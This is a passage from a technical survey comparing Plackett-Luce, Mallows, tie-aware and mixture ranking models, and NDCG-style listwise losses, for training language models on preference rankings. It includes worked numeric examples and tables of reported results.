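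The plain ranking loss treats a near-tie the same as a clear defeat. When reward-model scores are available, PRO therefore divides each losing response's score by a temperature equal to the reciprocal of its reward gap to the stage's winner. A response that trails by 0.1 has a temperature of 10, and one that trails by 2 has a temperature of 0.5. The winner gets the lowest temperature at that stage. This weakens the penalty on near-ties, but a response then has a different effective score at each stage, so the product is no longer a Plackett-Luce probability.

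Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on human preference pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues. They also made lists of three by adding a response from Alpaca-7B or ChatGPT and sorting each list with a reward model. A different reward model then graded the trained models, on a scale that runs to 100. BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference texts, served as a check on text quality. Removing parts of the method gave these results:

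| Version of PRO | Pairs: reward / BLEU | Lists with Alpaca: reward / BLEU | Lists with ChatGPT: reward / BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55.4 / 21.5 | 58.7 / 22.1 | 68.0 / 23.1 |
| No temperatures | 55.0 / 21.4 | 58.4 / 21.3 | 68.4 / 23.0 |
| No supervised term | 53.3 / 9.9 | 59.7 / 18.3 | 67.8 / 21.8 |
| Neither | 46.2 / 5.1 | 32.3 / 2.1 | 43.2 / 6.3 |

The last row is the plain Plackett-Luce likelihood with PRO's scores, and it did worst by far on all three datasets. A ranking loss only compares responses with each other, so training can reduce it by making every response in the list improbable, as long as the worse ones fall further. PRO's supervised term counteracts this by raising the probability of the best response, and PL-DPO scores each response relative to the reference policy.

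Song and colleagues also reasoned that a language model should approach perfect alignment with human preferences as the list grows without limit. But in their experiments a reward model sorted the extended lists, so longer lists would at best have aligned the language model with the reward model's rankings.

### Starling's seven-way rankings

In November 2023, Zhu, Frick and colleagues described *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, an early large use of the whole-ranking likelihood in reward modelling. They built the model from Llama2-7B-Chat, with the same design as InstructGPT's reward model. OpenAI had split its rankings into pairs, but Zhu and colleagues used the K-wise maximum likelihood estimator, which maximises the Plackett-Luce likelihood with the network's outputs as scores. Banghua Zhu, Jiantao Jiao and Michael Jordan had analysed that estimator earlier the same year.

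Their rankings came from Nectar, a dataset of 183,000 prompts with seven responses each and preferences from GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. Seven responses have 5,040 possible orderings. Splitting each ranking into all its pairs would produce 21 comparisons, while Plackett-Luce treats the ranking as six successive choices.

Zhu and colleagues warned that their reward model probably inherited GPT-4's biases, including a preference for longer responses and certain formats, and recommended adding high-quality human feedback to the data. No likelihood can remove a bias present in all the rankings, because the model fits whatever scores best explain the judge's choices. Zhu, Frick and colleagues, in *Starling-RM-34B*, later applied the same estimator and dataset to a larger model, Yi-34B-Chat. The two releases show that the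 loss is practical for reward models of these sizes, but not that it beats splitting the rankings into pairs. Testing that would require a second reward model trained on the same rankings as pairs.

### When the judge ranks only part of the list

Judges often order only the best k responses, in which case the Plackett-Luce product stops after k stages. The result equals the total probability of all complete rankings that begin with those k responses in that order. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B have probabilities of 0.486 and 0.179, which add up to 0.665, the probability that A comes first. The developer therefore does not have to guess an order for the remaining responses or treat them as tied.

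However, the unranked responses must stay in the denominators. Suppose that A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, that judges rank them an unlimited number of times, and that a developer deletes the last response from every ranking before fitting the model. The fitted scores are then 1.00, 0.19 and 0. C stays in the data only when it has beaten A or B, so the remaining data make it look much better than it is. The top-2 likelihood, which keeps all three responses in the first denominator, recovers the true scores.

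When the judge names only the best response, k is one and a single classification remains. With the implicit reward as the score, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{q_w^{\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} q_j^{\beta}} = -\log \sigma\Big(-\log \sum_{l \neq w} e^{\beta \log q_l - \beta \log q_w}\Big)$$

where w is the winner. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, introduced this loss as Softmax-DPO for language models that recommend items to users. The item that a user chose next is the winner, and sampled items that the user did not choose are the losers. Such data contain no order among the losers, so there is nothing for later stages to fit. With a single loser, the formula becomes the DPO loss. STAIF (2026) also covers the case where only the best response is known.

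Song and colleagues tested how much the later stages contribute when a full ranking is available. Keeping only PRO's first contrast lowered the reward from 58.7 to 58.1 on the lists with Alpaca responses and from 68.0 to 67.8 on those with ChatGPT responses. The losses are small, but in a list of three the first contrast omits only the comparison between the bottom two responses, while in a list of seven it omits five later stages.

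The full likelihood can also use judgements without any safe pairs, such as four responses sorted into two good ones and two bad ones. Under Plackett-Luce, the probability of that judgement is the sum of two top-2 probabilities, one for each order of the good responses. This takes little compute when there are few good responses, but the number of terms is the factorial of the number of good responses, which is 24 for four and 40,320 for eight.

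### Rankings in reinforcement fine-tuning

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a language model on the results of its own attempts at a task, such as fixing a program or finding an answer with a search tool. De Vries and colleagues argue that an attempt's total reward, called its return, is often sparse, noisy and hard to compare across tasks, and that judging which attempts went better is more reliable. They therefore use a ranking likelihood in control as inference, a framework that treats the search for a good policy as a problem in Bayesian statistics.

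In the usual form of this framework, the researcher supposes that an attempt was observed to be optimal, and makes the probability of this observation proportional to the exponential of the attempt's return. Conditioning the current policy on the observation multiplies each attempt's probability by that exponential and rescales the results to sum to one. DPO starts from the same closed form, with β equal to one.

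De Vries and colleagues replaced the single attempt with a batch B of N independent attempts, and the imagined observation with a ranking of the batch. If Φ(B) is the probability of that ranking, then for any policy π′

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{B \sim \pi}\big[\Phi(B)\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{B \sim \pi'}\big[\log \Phi(B)\big] - N\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)$$

The left-hand side is the log-probability of the ranking under the current policy π. Raising the right-hand side means finding a policy π′ that stays close to π and whose batches make the ranking likely. The penalty for moving away from π has a factor of N because the divergences of independent attempts add up. The ranking loss and the penalty both follow from this inequality, so the researcher does not have to add the penalty separately.

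The likelihood reduces to Bradley-Terry and the method to DPO when Φ is Plackett-Luce, the batch has two attempts, and the score is the log-ratio between the policies. The temperature in the formula corresponds to 1/β in DPO. The framework also allows other ranking likelihoods, so the derivation shows how to combine Plackett-Luce with a KL penalty but gives no independent reason to think that judges' rankings follow Plackett-Luce.

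If only the winner is observed, Φ is the first factor of the Plackett-Luce product. From there, de Vries and colleagues arrive at group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method that compares each attempt with the average of its group. If each attempt's weight is the exponential of its return, the log of the first factor is the attempt's return minus the log of the sum of all the exponentials. GRPO subtracts the mean return instead. For returns of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the exact formula gives −0.74 for the success and −1.74 for each failure, while GRPO gives 0.75 and −0.25. Both put the success one point above each failure. But GRPO's version is an upper bound on the original objective, so raising it does not guarantee that the objective rises.

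The derivation also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, so that rankings of different batches agree with a single underlying order. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes cyclic preferences. They add that the best attempt overall would win any batch that contains it, but this is true only when the ranking has no noise, since under Plackett-Luce the best attempt is only the most likely winner.

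The tested algorithm, Follow the Winners, does not minimise a Plackett-Luce loss. It draws small batches from a store of past attempts, keeps the best few of each batch and trains the model to imitate them. On a search task, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, answered 35.5% of questions correctly with this method, compared with a published 33.6% for GRPO. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the algorithm performed about as well as GRPO and PPO when it kept the best one or two of five attempts. When it kept three, the success rate peaked at around 40% and then collapsed. Sokoban attempts either succeed or fail, so when a batch had fewer than three successes, the kept attempts included failures, and the model learned to imitate those too.

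## The case for other probability models of rankings

Plackett-Luce has a simple formula because it assumes that the odds of choosing one response over another don't depend on the rest of the list, and that judges rank responses from the top down. Researchers who prefer other models doubt one or both assumptions. Some keep a score for each response but change how the scores determine choices. Others drop scores, allow ties, or model several groups of judges at once.

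### Near-copies in the candidate list

Suppose judges choose response B over response A half the time, so Plackett-Luce gives the two equal scores. Now add A′, which is A with a few words changed and so has the same score. Plackett-Luce predicts that judges will pick each of the three first a third of the time, so B's share drops from a half to a third although nobody's taste has changed. If half the judges like the approach in A and half like the approach in B, then B should keep its half, and A and A′ should split the rest.

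The noisy-sorting view of the model explains the error. Plackett-Luce adds an independent random draw to each score, so the answer that A and A′ share gets two chances at a high draw, while B gets one. But a judge who happens to favor A will also favor A′, so their draws should be almost the same.

*RLHF and IIA* (2023) makes this argument with the one-word messages "dog", "cat" and "feline". Adding "feline" to the options should not make anyone less likely to choose "dog". Almost any text has near-equivalents, so human preferences between texts violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Estimating preferences under that assumption can lead to rewarding a language model for writing undesirable messages. The problem is worse with the lists used in training because, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out, responses sampled from one model tend to cluster around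 a few meanings and styles.

How far near-copies distort the fitted scores depends on the likelihood. Suppose that half the judges rank A and A′ (in random order) above B, and the other half rank B first. Fixing the scores of A and A′ at 0 and fitting B to an unlimited number of these rankings gives:

| Likelihood | Score of B | Implied chance that B beats A | Implied chance that B comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
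| All pairs, Bradley-Terry | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Best response only | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Full ranking, Plackett-Luce | −0.25 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| True frequencies | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |

No row matches both true frequencies. The full ranking does worst because a judge who picks one version of A always picks the other next, and Plackett-Luce counts the second pick as another loss for B.

All-pairs splitting gets the pairs right here, but it does not protect against near-copies in general. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) calls a training procedure robust to approximate clones if adding a sufficiently close copy of a response barely changes the other rewards and gives the copy almost the same reward as the original. Standard reward learning with Bradley-Terry fails this test. The failure arises when the judges' choices do not fit Bradley-Terry exactly, which makes the scores a compromise between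 conflicting pairs.

For example, suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and judges get every pair right 70% of the time. Bradley-Terry cannot reproduce this, because it makes the gap between A and C the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. The best fit puts A 0.58 points above B. If we add an exact copy of C, that gap shrinks to 0.44, because comparisons with C now count twice in the fit.

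The proposed remedy gives less weight to responses that are similar to others in the data, so that a cluster of copies does not count as many separate responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that the weighted loss is robust if preference probabilities change gradually as the text changes. However, *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* notes that letting additional responses change the rewards may be useful if the original ones were unrepresentative.

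### Building a ranking from the bottom

Some judges may instead eliminate the worst response at each step, which reverses the signs of the scores in the formula. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, this changes the probability of the ranking A, C, B:

$$\text{from the top: } \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}+e^{0}} \times \frac{e^{0}}{e^{1}+e^{0}} = 0.179$$

$$\text{from the bottom: } \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-2}+e^{-1}+e^{0}} \times \frac{e^{0}}{e^{-2}+e^{0}} = 0.216$$

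Partial rankings are harder to use with the bottom-up version. If a judge reports only the best two of five responses, the other three were eliminated first in an unknown order, so the analyst has to sum over the possible orders.

Ragain and Ugander (*Choosing to Rank*, 2018) call the two procedures repeated selection and repeated elimination, and proved that either one gives probabilities that sum to one over all complete rankings, whatever rule the judge uses for each choice. A researcher can therefore replace the softmax with a rule that lets the other items on the list affect the odds of choosing one item over another, and still train by summing the log-probabilities of the individual choices. On sushi preferences, ranked-choice elections, car races and search results, models built this way assigned higher likelihood to held-out rankings than either Plackett-Luce or the Mallows model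 did.

### The Mallows family

The statistician Colin Mallows proposed a model in 1957 that needs no scores. It starts from a central ranking π* and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it:

$$P(\pi) = \frac{q^{\,d(\pi^*,\,\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} q^{\,d(\pi^*,\,\pi')}}, \qquad 0 < q < 1$$

Here d is a distance between rankings and q is the dispersion. When q is close to 0, almost every judge reports the central ranking, and when q is close to 1, all rankings are about equally likely. Mallows used the Kendall distance, which counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. Other distances give other models in the family.

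Most of these models are hard to use when judges see only some of the items. Their formulas describe a ranking of all the items, but a candidate list is a tiny sample of the responses a language model could write. The probability of choosing A from the list is the sum of the probabilities of all rankings of the full set that place A above the other listed responses. Feng and Tang (2022), in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices*, report that even for a single choice under the Kendall distance, the best method known uses a fast Fourier transform and takes time that grows as n² log n for n items. They knew of no effective way to estimate any such model from ranked choices.

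Their solution was a new distance, the reverse major index. Number the items by their place in the central ranking, so that π(i) is the number of the item in position i. The distance is

$$d_R(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \mathbf{1}[\pi(i) > \pi(i+1)]\,(n-i)$$

It looks only at neighbours, and adds a penalty wherever an item stands directly above one that should have preceded it. The penalty is largest at the top of the list. With central ranking A, B, C and q = 0.5, the two distances give:

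| Ranking | Kendall distance | Probability | Reverse major index | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.381 | 0 | 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.190 | 1 | 0.190 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.190 | 2 | 0.095 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.095 | 1 | 0.190 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.095 | 2 | 0.095 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.048 | 3 | 0.048 |

Under the new distance, the sum over rankings collapses. If a judge sees M items, the probability of choosing the one that ranks i-th among them is

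$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{q^{\,i-1}}{1 + q + \dots + q^{M-1}}$$

Items that the judge does not see do not affect the probabilities. In the table, A beats both B and C with probability 0.667. Under the Kendall distance, A beats B with probability 0.667 but C with probability 0.762, because B lies between A and C and affects the probability even when a judge compares only those two.

A drawback of the closed form is that a judge who has put B first is then twice as likely to pick C as A, even though A heads the central ranking. It is hard to imagine real judges doing this. The problem affects rankings of two or more places but not single choices.

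Feng and Tang tested the model on the sushi preferences of 5,000 people. When the training data came from only a few different menus, the model predicted choices from other menus better than Plackett-Luce or the Kendall version did. They had to fit the Kendall version with a heuristic, which they proved can miss the true parameters, so that comparison is partly a test of estimation methods. They caution that the basic model works best when a population roughly agrees on one ranking.

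### Ranked Choice Preference Optimization

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, brought this model to language-model training. Their framework, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, treats a prompt as the context of a choice and the candidate responses as the products on offer. A developer can use any model of ranked choices that meets two conditions. Its probabilities must depend on the prompt and the list of candidates only through the rewards of the listed responses, and its log-likelihood must be simple enough for gradient training. The loss is the negative log-probability of the observed choice, computed with the implicit reward.

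With Bradley-Terry, this framework gives DPO. With Plackett-Luce, it gives Softmax-DPO when the judge names only the best response, and PL-DPO stopped after k stages when the judge ranks the top k. The framework's new losses come from the reverse major index.

For these, Tang and Feng set the reward of a response equal to minus its place in the central ranking, so sorting the responses by implicit reward gives the central ranking. The term β log Z(x) moves every reward by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged. Let s₁, …, s_K be the implicit rewards of the responses in the judge's order, and let φ(x) be the dispersion for prompt x, the q of the earlier formulas. Leaving out terms that training cannot change, the losses are

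$$\ell_{\text{pair}} = -\log\varphi(x)\;\mathbf{1}[s_1 < s_2]$$

$$\ell_{\text{best}} = -\log\varphi(x) \sum_{j=2}^{K} \mathbf{1}[s_1 < s_j]$$

$$\ell_{\text{top-}k} = -\log\varphi(x) \left( \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} (K-i)\,\mathbf{1}[s_i < s_{i+1}] + \sum_{j=k+1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[s_k < s_j] \right)$$

The best-only loss counts the responses that the language model wrongly scores above the winner. The top-k loss compares each ranked response with the next one down, then compares the last ranked response with each unranked one. When the judge ranks the top two of five responses, the comparison between first and second place has a weight of 4, and the three comparisons between second place and the unranked responses have a weight of 1 each. More than half of the total weight therefore falls on the comparison between first and second place, which may be the hardest one to judge.

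A count of errors has no useful gradient because it stays constant as the scores change, except for jumps where two scores cross. Tang and Feng therefore replaced each step function, such as **1**[s₁ < s₂], with the logistic function σ(s₂ − s₁), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

In the earlier PL-DPO example, the four implicit rewards in the judge's order were 1.2, 0.5, 0.8 and −0.5. With −log φ(x) set to 1, the exact best-only loss is 0 because the winner has the highest reward. The smoothed loss is σ(−0.7) + σ(−0.4) + σ(−1.7), or 0.89. The exact top-2 loss is 1 because the third response wrongly outscores the second. Its smoothed version is 3σ(−0.7) + σ(0.3) + σ(−1.0), or 1.84.

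The factor −log φ(x) gives more weight to prompts on which judges should agree. Most prompts have only one ranking, which is too little to estimate agreement, so Tang and Feng adapted a substitute from earlier work on Mallows models for pairs. It uses the entropy of the language model's next-token predictions, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The proxy is roughly

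$$-\log\varphi(x) \approx -\log\!\left(\frac{\text{average entropy per token}}{\log V}\right)$$

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and the average runs over all the responses in the list. If the average entropy is 10% of its maximum, the prompt has a weight of 2.3, and if it is 50%, the weight is 0.69.

This proxy measures how predictable the wording is, which may have little to do with how much judges agree. When a prompt asks for a poem, the next word is hard to predict, yet readers may all prefer the same poem. In Tang and Feng's experiments, a reward model ranked five responses to each prompt, so there was no disagreement between judges to estimate, and the factor served only to weight the prompts.

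### What order alone gains and gives up

In the exact version of the model, the better of two responses wins with probability 1/(1 + φ(x)), however much better it is. Tang and Feng suggest that this makes the method robust to noisy feedback. Under Bradley-Terry, an upset between responses with very different scores is almost impossible, so a single mislabelled pair can have a large effect. If the recorded loser scores six points above the winner, the DPO loss is 6.0, and it grows by almost one with each further point. For the same pair, the smoothed pairwise loss, again with −log φ(x) at 1, is 0.998, and it cannot exceed 1.

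The exact model doesn't represent how much better one response is than another. It assumes a fixed error rate, but people disagree more about close calls than about obvious ones. It also doesn't provide rewards on a meaningful scale, which a developer may need, for instance, to weigh quality against a KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

Smoothing restores some information about the size of the reward gap, because σ(s₂ − s₁) depends on it. Tang and Feng count this as an advantage, since the loss then favors confident rankings as well as correct ones. But the smoothed loss is no longer an exact likelihood. With φ(x) = 0.25 and equal rewards, for example, the smoothed formula gives each of the two possible outcomes a probability of 0.4, for a total of 0.8 instead of 1. The evidence for robustness therefore applies to a bounded loss inspired by the ranking model, rather than to the ranking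 model itself.

The model drops independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it doesn't solve the problem of near-copies. Suppose B ranks below A and q = 0.5, so judges choose B a third of the time. Adding a copy of A just below the original pushes B into third place and cuts its share to 0.14. Plackett-Luce, starting from the same odds, would cut it to 0.20. If B ranks above A instead, its share falls from 0.67 to 0.57, compared with 0.50 under Plackett-Luce. Because a strict ranking gives every copy its own place, copies most reduce the shares of the responses below them.

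### Rankings with ties

Annotators often find two responses equally good, but neither Plackett-Luce nor the Mallows models above can represent ties. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022) observes that explicit models for tied rankings are rare and most analysts use a model without ties together with some approximation.

Plackett-Luce rankings can be generated by giving each response a clock that rings at a random time and ranking the responses in the order their clocks ring. Time is continuous, so two clocks never ring at the same instant and there are no ties. The paper's alternative divides time into ticks and gives each clock a fixed chance of ringing at each tick. Responses whose clocks ring on the same tick are tied. If A's clock has a 50% chance per tick and B's has 25%, then A wins with probability 0.6, B wins with probability 0.2, and they tie with probability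 0.2. As the ticks become shorter, ties become rarer and the model approaches Plackett-Luce.

The Davidson-Luce model instead treats a tie as an extra option at each stage. For two responses, the probability of a tie is

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\delta\, e^{(s_1+s_2)/2}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \delta\, e^{(s_1+s_2)/2}}$$

where δ sets how common ties are. With δ = 1 and equal scores, a win for either response and a tie each have a probability of one third. With a gap of two points, the chance of a tie falls to 0.24.

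In longer lists, any group of responses may tie for a place, and the denominator needs a term for each possible group. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018), which describes the PlackettLuce software package, says that the number of terms rises rapidly with the size of the largest tie and that the software should work well for ties of up to four items. With nine responses and ties of up to four, the first stage alone has 255 terms, compared with nine in ordinary Plackett-Luce. For lists of four, the number is only 15, which adds negligible computation compared with running a language model.

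Ties also come up when developers test reward models. RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, has a category called "Ties" for prompts with several correct answers. Thies and colleagues had to leave this category out of a study of reward models because their method required a single best response.

### Judges who disagree

A single ranking model, with or without ties, treats differences between judges as noise around one shared taste. A mixture of Plackett-Luce models assumes several groups instead, each with its own scores:

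$$P(\tau \mid x) = \sum_{c=1}^{G} \alpha_c\, P_c(\tau \mid x)$$

Here G is the number of groups, α_c is the share of rankings that come from group c, and P_c is that group's Plackett-Luce probability. Each group satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, but the population need not, which can solve the problem of near-copies. If half the population strongly prefers A and the other half strongly prefers B, adding A′ splits the first group's choices and leaves B with about half of the total.

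The groups are hard to find when nobody has labelled them. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses and two equal groups of judges. One group ranks the responses A, B, C, D and the other B, A, D, C. Rankings of only three responses at a time show that half the judges prefer A to B and half prefer C to D, but not whether these are the same judges. Two equal groups with the rankings A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D would produce the same data. The paper adapts an earlier theorem to show that, with G groups, different mixtures can produce identical rankings when lists have at most 2G − 1 responses. Two groups therefore need lists of at least four responses, so pairs are not enough, and four groups need at least eight.

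In a test on synthetic data, Qwen-3-0.6B was trained on lists of two to eight responses from two to four known groups. When each list had only two responses and there were three or four groups, the trained model assigned rankings to groups no better than random guessing. With longer lists, it could recover the groups.

Most datasets have short lists, so Li and colleagues lengthen them by having the base model write extra responses, which they place below the ranked ones and leave unordered. This assumes that the extra responses are worse, which they checked using ranking models trained on each criterion of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. More than 81% of the new responses scored below the existing ones, and none reached the top two.

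Training then uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. The first step calculates how likely each ranking is to have come from each group. If two groups are equally large and a ranking has a probability of 0.4 under one and 0.1 under the other, it counts 80% towards the first group and 20% towards the second. The second step updates each group's scores, using these percentages as weights. The groups share one base language model, and each has its own adapter, a small set of additional trainable parameters.

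Scoring long lists for several groups takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues run the full model on only a few responses from each list and use the gradient to estimate the other scores by linear approximation. The average squared relative error stayed below 5% on models of up to 34 billion parameters, and the method reduced running time and memory use by up to a factor of three.

On UltraFeedback and PERSONA, a dataset of simulated people with different preferences, MoPLEx improved grouping accuracy by an average of 43.7% and ranking accuracy by 15.2% over a single Plackett-Luce model or a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. Tripling the list length gave a 4.6% gain over exact training on the original short lists. These results support mixtures when rankings come from clearly different sources. The UltraFeedback groups, however, were evaluation criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness,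 which may be easier to separate than people with overlapping tastes.

The theory also gives less support for longer lists than it seems to. Li and colleagues proved that the groups become identifiable if judges could have placed any response at the top, including the added ones. But in the training data, the added responses are always at the bottom by construction, and no judge has compared them with anything. The case for lengthening lists therefore rests on the experiments.

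Finding the groups also doesn't settle how a language model should respond to users who disagree. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) studied users whose preferences follow a mixture of Plackett-Luce models, where the language model offers each user k responses to choose from. They proved that the best win rate it can guarantee against any model that offers one response is k/(k + 1), which is 50% for one response and 80% for four. Reaching that rate requires varied responses, but training on a single reward tends to push a model towards the majority's favourite.

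### From pairs to the best of four

A reward model trained on pairs predicts how people will choose between two responses. Applying Plackett-Luce to its scores extends the prediction to longer lists, but only if the choice axiom holds. Thies and colleagues tested this extension in 2026 with the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For each prompt, they converted a model's scores for one correct and three incorrect responses into each response's probability of being the best.

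They then sorted the predictions into ten bins by predicted probability and compared the average prediction in each bin with the fraction of responses that were correct. If a model gives the responses in a bin an average 70% chance of being correct and only 55% of them are, that bin has an error of 15 points. The expected calibration error is the average of these errors, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

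Models with better calibration also tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, so a developer cannot infer one from the other. The correlation was strongest for safety and spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence tracks correctness less closely in mathematics because a small slip can make an answer completely wrong.

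The study includes no reward models trained on whole rankings, so it cannot show whether a different likelihood would have helped. It also measures calibration against correct answers, while Bradley-Terry training aims to predict people's preferences. A model could predict those preferences perfectly and still be badly calibrated on mathematics if people often prefer a confident wrong answer.

Thies and colleagues' experiments on smaller, conventional ranking datasets bear more directly on the choice of model. On rankings of films and political parties, separate classifiers for each pair were the best calibrated on pairs. When they combined these classifiers into a Plackett-Luce model, the result was poorly calibrated. Plackett-Luce models trained on full rankings were generally poorly calibrated too, and Mallows models were worse, partly because the version tested used one central ranking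 for all cases.

### Whether Plackett-Luce is close enough

Defenders of Plackett-Luce can accept most of these criticisms and still prefer it. A large network can fit a separate score to each response for each prompt, so the model does not have to assume the same preferences or level of agreement for all prompts. The larger the gap between two scores, the more certain the predicted order. The model's errors may also matter little in practice. Ragain and Ugander found that their richer models predicted the top item about as well as Plackett-Luce did, and were much better only at predicting the lower places. A developer who mainly wants a language model to produce the best response may not need to predict those places.

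Even a flexible network scores each response independently of the rest of the list, so no amount of data can teach it to lower the scores of near-copies A and A′ only when both are present. But a developer can remove such copies before anyone ranks the list, which is simpler than changing the likelihood. Richer models also must learn how particular items affect one another, which is hard when most language-model responses appear in only one list.

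The source of the rankings also matters. Near-copies, the direction of ranking and disagreement between groups are problems in describing how people choose. A reward model that scores each response separately and sorts the scores avoids them, since adding A′ to a list cannot change the order of A and B. Tang and Feng's training data came from such a reward model. Their reverse-major-index losses achieved higher plain win rates than DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The gain probably came from the bounded penalty and the way the losses weight comparisons and prompts; it did not come from describing a noisy judge more accurately.

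## The case for ranking metrics and divergences instead of a likelihood

A likelihood describes how a judge might have produced a ranking. Researchers who train on ranking metrics or divergences see little use for that description, because the developer wants better responses and doesn't need to predict how annotators will rank them.

One complaint is that a likelihood penalizes an ordering according to how improbable the model finds it, regardless of where in the list the model and the judge disagree. In the earlier example, where A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the Plackett-Luce loss is 1.53 if the judge swaps the top two responses and 1.72 if the judge swaps the bottom two. The bottom swap gets the larger loss, even though a user who sees only the best response would never notice it.

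Likelihoods of orderings also do not depend on how much better one response is than another. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compares a list with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 to one with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Plackett-Luce and all-pairs splitting treat the two lists identically, although the order of the second is nearly arbitrary.

In *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (2024, later retitled *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment*), Zhou, Wang and Yu argue that developers judge language models by win rates but train them on losses that do not measure win rates. A model with a lower loss may therefore not have a higher win rate.

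### LiPO's common scheme

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, treated preference training as a search problem. The prompt takes the place of the query, and the K responses take the place of the documents. Each response has a label ψ between 0 and 1 for its quality and a score s, which is the implicit reward. A training method is then a choice of loss that compares labels with scores:

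| Loss | Formula for one list | Method for language models | Uses label values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise squared error | $\sum_k (\psi_k - s_k)^2$ | – | Yes |
| Pointwise cross-entropy | $-\sum_k [\psi_k \log\sigma(s_k) + (1-\psi_k)\log(1-\sigma(s_k))]$ | – | Yes |
| Pairwise logistic | $\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j} \log(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)})$ | DPO | No |
| Pairwise hinge | $\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j} \max(0,\,1-(s_i-s_j))$ | SLiC | No |
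| ListMLE | minus the log of the Plackett-Luce probability | PL-DPO | No |
| Softmax | $-\sum_k \frac{\psi_k}{\sum_j \psi_j} \log \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$ | NCE | Yes |
| Lambda | weighted pairwise logistic | LiPO-λ | Yes |

SLiC stops increasing the gap between two responses' scores once the gap reaches one. Noise contrastive estimation (NCE) uses a version of the ListNet loss.

The pointwise losses fit each implicit reward to a label, so the unknown term β log Z(x) does not cancel as it does in losses that compare responses. Both pointwise losses did far worse than DPO in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

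The labels came from an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, trained on human preferences to estimate the probability that one response beats another. Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt from a 770-million-parameter model, compared every pair, and averaged each response's chances of winning:

$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} P(y_k \succ y_i)$$

The sum includes the response's comparison with itself, which counts as about one half, so the labels in a list always average about 0.5. Eight excellent responses get the same average label as eight poor ones. The word "quality" therefore overstates what the values measure, which is how clearly a response beats the others in its list.

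### The LiPO-λ weight

LiPO-λ adapts LambdaLoss, a method from search, and keeps the DPO loss for every pair but multiplies it by a weight:

$$\ell_\lambda = \sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j} \Delta_{ij} \log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j| \cdot \left| \frac{1}{D(p_i)} - \frac{1}{D(p_j)} \right|$$

The gain G = 2^ψ − 1 grows with the label ψ. The discount D(p) = log₂(1 + p) grows with p, the response's position in the list sorted by the language model's own scores. Dividing the gain by the discount leaves a response in first place with its full gain, one in second place with 63% of it, and one in third place with half.

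Suppose responses A, B and C, listed from best to worst, have implicit rewards of 0.5, 0.8 and −0.5, so the model wrongly ranks B first. The table gives the weights for clearly separated labels (0.8, 0.5 and 0.2) and for nearly tied ones (0.52, 0.50 and 0.48).

| Pair | DPO loss | Weight, separated labels | Weight, nearly tied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.854 | 0.121 | 0.0073 |
| A over C | 0.313 | 0.078 | 0.0051 |
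| B over C | 0.241 | 0.133 | 0.0097 |

The weighted losses add up to 0.159 for the list with separated labels and 0.010 for the near-tied list, which therefore contributes about a sixteenth as much. Unweighted DPO gives both lists a loss of 1.41. Exact ties add nothing to the weighted loss, because the sum covers only pairs with different labels.

B over C has the largest weight because the model ranks B first and C third, even though it already orders that pair correctly. Once training lifts A above B, the weight of A over C rises from 0.078 to 0.296, and that of B over C falls to 0.035. Positions change only when two scores cross, so between crossings the weights are constant and the gradient comes from the logistic terms. Liu and colleagues tested versions of the weight without the gain or without the discount, and the complete version did best on both of their datasets. *Language Chain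 in Alignment* (2026) uses the same weight with implicit rewards to align models across languages.

### Discounted cumulative gain

The LiPO-λ weight is the amount by which a ranking metric would change if the two responses traded places. That metric, discounted cumulative gain (DCG), adds up the discounted gains of the whole list. Dividing it by the highest value the list could reach gives normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG):

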